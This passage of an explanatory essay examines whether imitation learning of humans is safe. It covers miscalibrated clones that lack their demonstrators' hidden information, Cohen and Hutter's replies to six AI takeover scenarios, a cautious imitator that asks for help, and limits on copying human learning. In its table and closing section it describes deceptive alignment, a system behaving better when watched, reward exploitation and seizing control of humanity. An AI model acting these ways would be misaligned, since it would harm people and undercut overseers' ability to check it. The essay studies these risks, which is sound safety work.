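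Scoring a separate statement of confidence comes closer to what Gao wanted, since the model can revise the number without changing the answer. Damani and colleagues used no KL penalty, but a program could check every answer in their training data, which leaves less room for exploiting the reward. Che and colleagues also limit their claims to tasks whose answers a program can check. Gao was concerned about rewards that people write by hand or that another model learns, and neither group tested whether calibration can improve under those rewards without other behaviour getting worse.

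## Does the problem undermine the claim that imitating humans is safe?

The broad claim that imitating humans is safe does not hold. If the human knew more than the clone, the clone can cause accidents that no demonstrator ever caused, even though each of its actions is one that people take. The problem does little to undermine the narrower claim that a clone of humans would be very unlikely to seize control of the world and wipe out humanity, because lacking facts doesn't give a clone that aim.

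### The copycat and the blocks

Paul Christiano described the appeal of imitation in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an entry from his blog on AI control. He imagines a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Its main safety advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place, and this is easy to understand without complicated theory.

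Christiano considered the case where the user knows more. The user could operate the machine by remote control, so that both produce the same kind of output. The user would still have inputs that the machine lacks, but Christiano expected this could be treated as part of the prediction problem, since the machine can predict the user's behaviour from its own sensor readings. He considered this an objection that turns out not to be too serious.

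Gao starts from the same point. A machine that predicts the user from its own sensors accounts for the inputs it lacks by learning the user's policy averaged over them. But it also has to act on its predictions, which is why the delivery clone takes 42% of parcels to the wrong door. Remote control would reduce the problem if the user also had to rely on the machine's sensors, which would be a form of blindfold.

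Christiano rejected the copycat for a different reason, which is that the imitator may be less capable than the human. Suppose a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds in 95% of trials. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in almost exactly the way the person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best if it fails every time.

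To check this, suppose the robot fails with probability f and otherwise stacks slowly. The person never stacks slowly, so the two do the same thing with probability 0.05 × f, which is largest when f = 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, and about 3 if it always fails. The ordinary cloning objective can't rank the robot's options, because every option gives the fast stack a probability of zero. If the developer discards the recordings that the robot can't reproduce, only the failures remain, and the clone learns to fail.

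The robot should stack slowly, but the person never does. Likewise, the delivery staff's clone should phone, although the staff never do. Christiano concluded that imitation doesn't guarantee that an agent will do only what its user would do, "and moreover we don't even want such a guarantee". He suggested falling back on maximisation. A system could infer the person's goals and pursue them, or maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Since maximisation has its own problems, he also thought it worth trying to repair direct imitation.

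### The argument that imitators will not cause extinction

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the much narrower claim that a sufficiently advanced learner trained to imitate humans would very likely not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few would accept human extinction if they had it. A learner that did both would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human, which an advanced imitator should not be. For this reason, they expect anyone who predicts a catastrophe to justify every step of the scenario.

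They reply to six such stories. The attention director and the rational subroutine come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Cartesian demon from Christiano, the simplicity of optimality from David Krueger, character destiny from Gwern Branwen, and deceptive alignment from Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Not all of these writers think their story is likely. Christiano considers his possible, and Branwen considers his plausible enough to discuss.

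| Argument | How the danger would arise | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attention director | Good prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part that chooses could seize resources in order to predict better. | That part has only ever affected a short computation, so it has no reason to model its effects on the outside world. |
| Cartesian demon | The learner takes seriously the idea that distant intelligent beings produced its data and will insert harmful "mistakes". | A simpler explanation fits the same data without the beings. |
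| Simplicity of optimality | "Achieve X optimally" is simpler than "achieve X as a human would", so the learner adopts it. | Human behaviour is easy to distinguish from optimal behaviour, and the learner has to fit all its data. |
| Character destiny | A text imitator comes to believe it is in a story about an AI that takes over, and continues the story. | A human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of one would not write a working plan. |
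| Rational subroutine | Imitating human planning requires a planner, which discovers that control over people serves its ends. | A planner produces plans, but nothing in the argument shows that the learner would carry them out. |
| Deceptive alignment | A part with its own goal imitates well during training to protect itself, then acts on its goal. | Such a part is unlikely to form the necessary beliefs about training, and training would wear it away because it does nothing for accuracy. |

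Cohen and Hutter are less sure of the last reply than of the replies that apply to any kind of model, because part of it depends on the network's design.

None of the six arguments is about a difference in knowledge between the human and the learner. The closest is in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), where Krueger mainly worries that a learner might copy human planning imperfectly. For example, a person plans over a limited period, but the learner might infer a version of that planning without the limit. In a closing list of further considerations, Krueger notes that the human may have "privileged access to context", and that the learner's solution may look very different without it. Cohen and Hutter leave this point out of their version of his argument.

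### What the guarantee still covers

The averaged policy gives an action a positive probability only if the human would take it for some value of the hidden information that is consistent with the situation. An ideal clone in situation x therefore takes only actions that the human might take in x. But this guarantee doesn't extend to the results of those actions, because the clone may act as though the hidden information had the wrong value.

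Suppose an engineer opens the gates of a dam when the water is high, but only after a ranger has radioed that the valley below is empty. The valley is empty on 80% of high-water days, and the ranger always reports it. A clone that receives the water level but not the ranger's reports opens the gates on a random 80% of those days. It floods an occupied valley on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of high-water days, although the engineer, who opened the gates just as often, never did. An engineer who had only the water level to go on would have called the ranger first.

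Whether a clone is indistinguishable from a human depends on what the observer knows. Someone who sees only the water level and the gates can't tell the clone from the engineer, but someone who also hears the radio can do so within days.

The dam example also shows a limit of Cohen and Hutter's reasoning. They argue that a good imitator won't take control of humanity, because no human ever has. The same reasoning implies that the engineer's clone would never flood an occupied valley, which is false. Their conclusion is more secure because taking control would require a long series of skilled actions that no human has ever completed, whatever they knew. A flood requires only one familiar action at the wrong time. Their argument doesn't cover such accidents, which could be very serious if the clone controls dangerous machinery.

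Even the guarantee about actions can fail after a wrong guess, because the clone may face a situation that no recording covers, such as the open box with a frog in it. But if the clone knows more than the demonstrator, the guarantee extends to results, although a human simulator will still repeat the human's errors.

### A learner that asks for help

One way to make imitation safer is to have the learner hand over to the human when it is unsure what the human would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, analyse a learner that does this for as long as it runs. They wanted it to work where nobody can restart the environment after a mistake, as when a sales representative deals with a real client. At each step, the learner does the following:

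1. It ranks its candidate models of the demonstrator by how probable they are, given the choices that the demonstrator has made so far.
2. It keeps each candidate whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that candidate and all those ranked above it. The developer sets α to a small number.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives.
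4. It chooses an action according to these lowest probabilities. If the candidates disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner lets the demonstrator choose.

If h is the history so far, the probability of asking is

θ = 1 − Σ_a min π′(a|h),

where the minimum is over the candidates π′ that the learner has kept. Suppose one candidate says that the delivery staff choose the front door 70% of the time, and another says 50%. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for the front door and 0.3 for the back. The learner therefore chooses a door itself for 80% of parcels and hands over the other 20%.

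Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The travel agent works by intuition and couldn't write down how often each client wants each feature. The learner considers about half a million models of her. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit. The stated frequencies imply that about 12,300 steps in each run needed a recommendation, so the learner asked for help with about 4% of them.

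They prove that requests become rare over time and that the learner comes to act as the demonstrator does, with high probability if α is small enough. They also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the learner in charge. But the bounds are very loose. If every model of the travel agent is equally probable at the start, the upper limit on the sum of θ³ over all steps is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. The proofs also assume that one of the candidate models is exactly right, which the researchers concede is often unrealistic.

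*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes using this cautious imitator to restrain reinforcement learning. Normally, a KL penalty keeps the model close to an ordinary imitator, but that imitator can't confidently rule out every strange action, and training can exploit the ones it leaves open. With the cautious imitator, the rule becomes roughly "Don't do anything I might never do". The model may need human help indefinitely. The rule would also penalise the delivery clone for phoning, which the staff never do.

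### Can disagreement reveal hidden information?

The learner asks for help when its candidates disagree about what the staff will do, and hidden information need not cause disagreement. Suppose the two candidates for the delivery staff start equally probable and α is 0.001. Each time the learner leaves a parcel to the staff, it sees one of their real choices. If the staff go to the front door 70% of the time, the learner discards the other candidate after roughly 85 requests, spread over about 420 parcels. With only one candidate left, it never asks again. It now predicts exactly how often the staff go to the front door, but it makes as many wrong deliveries as the ordinary clone.

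The theorem about unlikely events doesn't rule this out, because it requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that an action has the same effect whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it. If the correct door is hidden from the learner, the staff's trips to the front door always succeed, while the learner's succeed 70% of the time. Fairness therefore fails in terms of what the learner can observe.

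A visible mistake can make the candidates disagree again. If a tenant complains about a missing parcel, the candidates may differ about what the staff would do next, because the staff never caused such a complaint. The learner would then ask, as it would after finding a frog in the box game. It could also avoid self-delusion, because its history records who chose each action. But it would ask only after a mistake, which would be too late for the people below the dam.

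To ask before its first mistake, the learner would have to consider how well its own actions are likely to turn out, as well as what the demonstrator would do. Recordings of a demonstrator who always succeeded don't show how well the learner's actions would turn out.

### When the human goes on learning

A clone that starts with the same knowledge as its demonstrator may fall behind later, because people learn on the job. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a clone can't copy this ability. He imagines a model that watches a program learn to play the Atari game Breakout by adjusting its own weights over a million steps. The model's weights are fixed after training, so its internal activity alone would have to reproduce the effect of those adjustments. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but Byrnes thinks a real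 network could not.

Byrnes says a language model can imitate "Joe today" and also Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics that its training text covers. But he doubts that it can imitate Joe's learning well enough to imitate someone who spends years developing a new field. He proposes a test: remove all linear algebra from the training text, then give the trained model textbooks on the subject to read. He predicts that the model would fail to build on them, though he says nobody has run the experiment.

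One commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself. A single pass through the network allows only a limited number of successive reasoning steps, but each word the model writes becomes input for the next pass, so the total can be much larger. Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to write explanations it can use later. Byrnes answered that the model has to make sense of its notes with the same fixed weights, so notes about unfamiliar concepts would be as hard to understand as the textbook.

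Another commenter worried that the same argument, made ten years ago, would have ruled out imitating an expert on an eight-hour programming task. Byrnes doesn't think such tasks require new learning from a model that has already read billions of lines of code. It is hard to say who is right without a test like the one on linear algebra. Byrnes warns readers not to infer from his post that language models can't reach superintelligence.

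If he is right, the knowledge gap grows after deployment. The delivery staff will learn where next year's tenants are, while a clone with fixed weights will keep acting on last year's pattern. A developer could add a separate learning process, but the result would no longer be a pure imitator, and Cohen and Hutter's argument would not automatically apply to it. The developer could instead search for a learning process that matches the human's own, but Byrnes thinks this would take too much computation, since researchers currently use this kind of search mostly to tune a handful of settings.

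### Harm from ignorance and harm by intent

The clone floods the valley by accident, whereas the stories that Cohen and Hutter reject mostly involve some part of a system pursuing its own ends. The two kinds of harm call for different checks. An inspector who checks whether ten of the delivery clone's parcels reached the correct addresses has a 99.6% chance of finding at least one mistake, because the clone should behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. A system that intended harm might behave better when watched. But even for accidents, checking results can easily miss rare ones. If one action in 10,000 goes wrong, 1,000 checks will miss the problem about 90% of the time.

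In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Gao considers the problem serious for superhuman systems, including those in which a clone is only one component. He worries that the clone could silently add confident false assumptions to the larger system's reasoning. Later steps that relied on them could then go wrong, even if the rest of the system was well calibrated.

Developers usually train assistants further with rewards, so pure clones may matter less over time. But this training reduces the problem only if the reward favours asking or admitting doubt at the right times, and a simple right-or-wrong reward favours guessing. Reward training can also weaken the case for safety. Cohen and Hutter see a much greater risk of extinction from reinforcement learners and other systems that plan over the long term than from pure imitators, because developers train these systems to be as competent as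 possible rather than as human-like as possible. They advise regulators to treat pure imitators separately.

A developer who uses rewards to correct a clone's overconfidence gives up some of the safety claimed for imitating humans. How much probably depends on the reward. Scoring a single answer and its stated confidence does little to encourage planning beyond that answer, while rewarding results over months of work could encourage long-term planning.

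Gao is nevertheless optimistic about finding a solution. He expects superhuman clones to be miscalibrated for the same reasons as current ones, so researchers can demonstrate the problem and test remedies on the models they already have.
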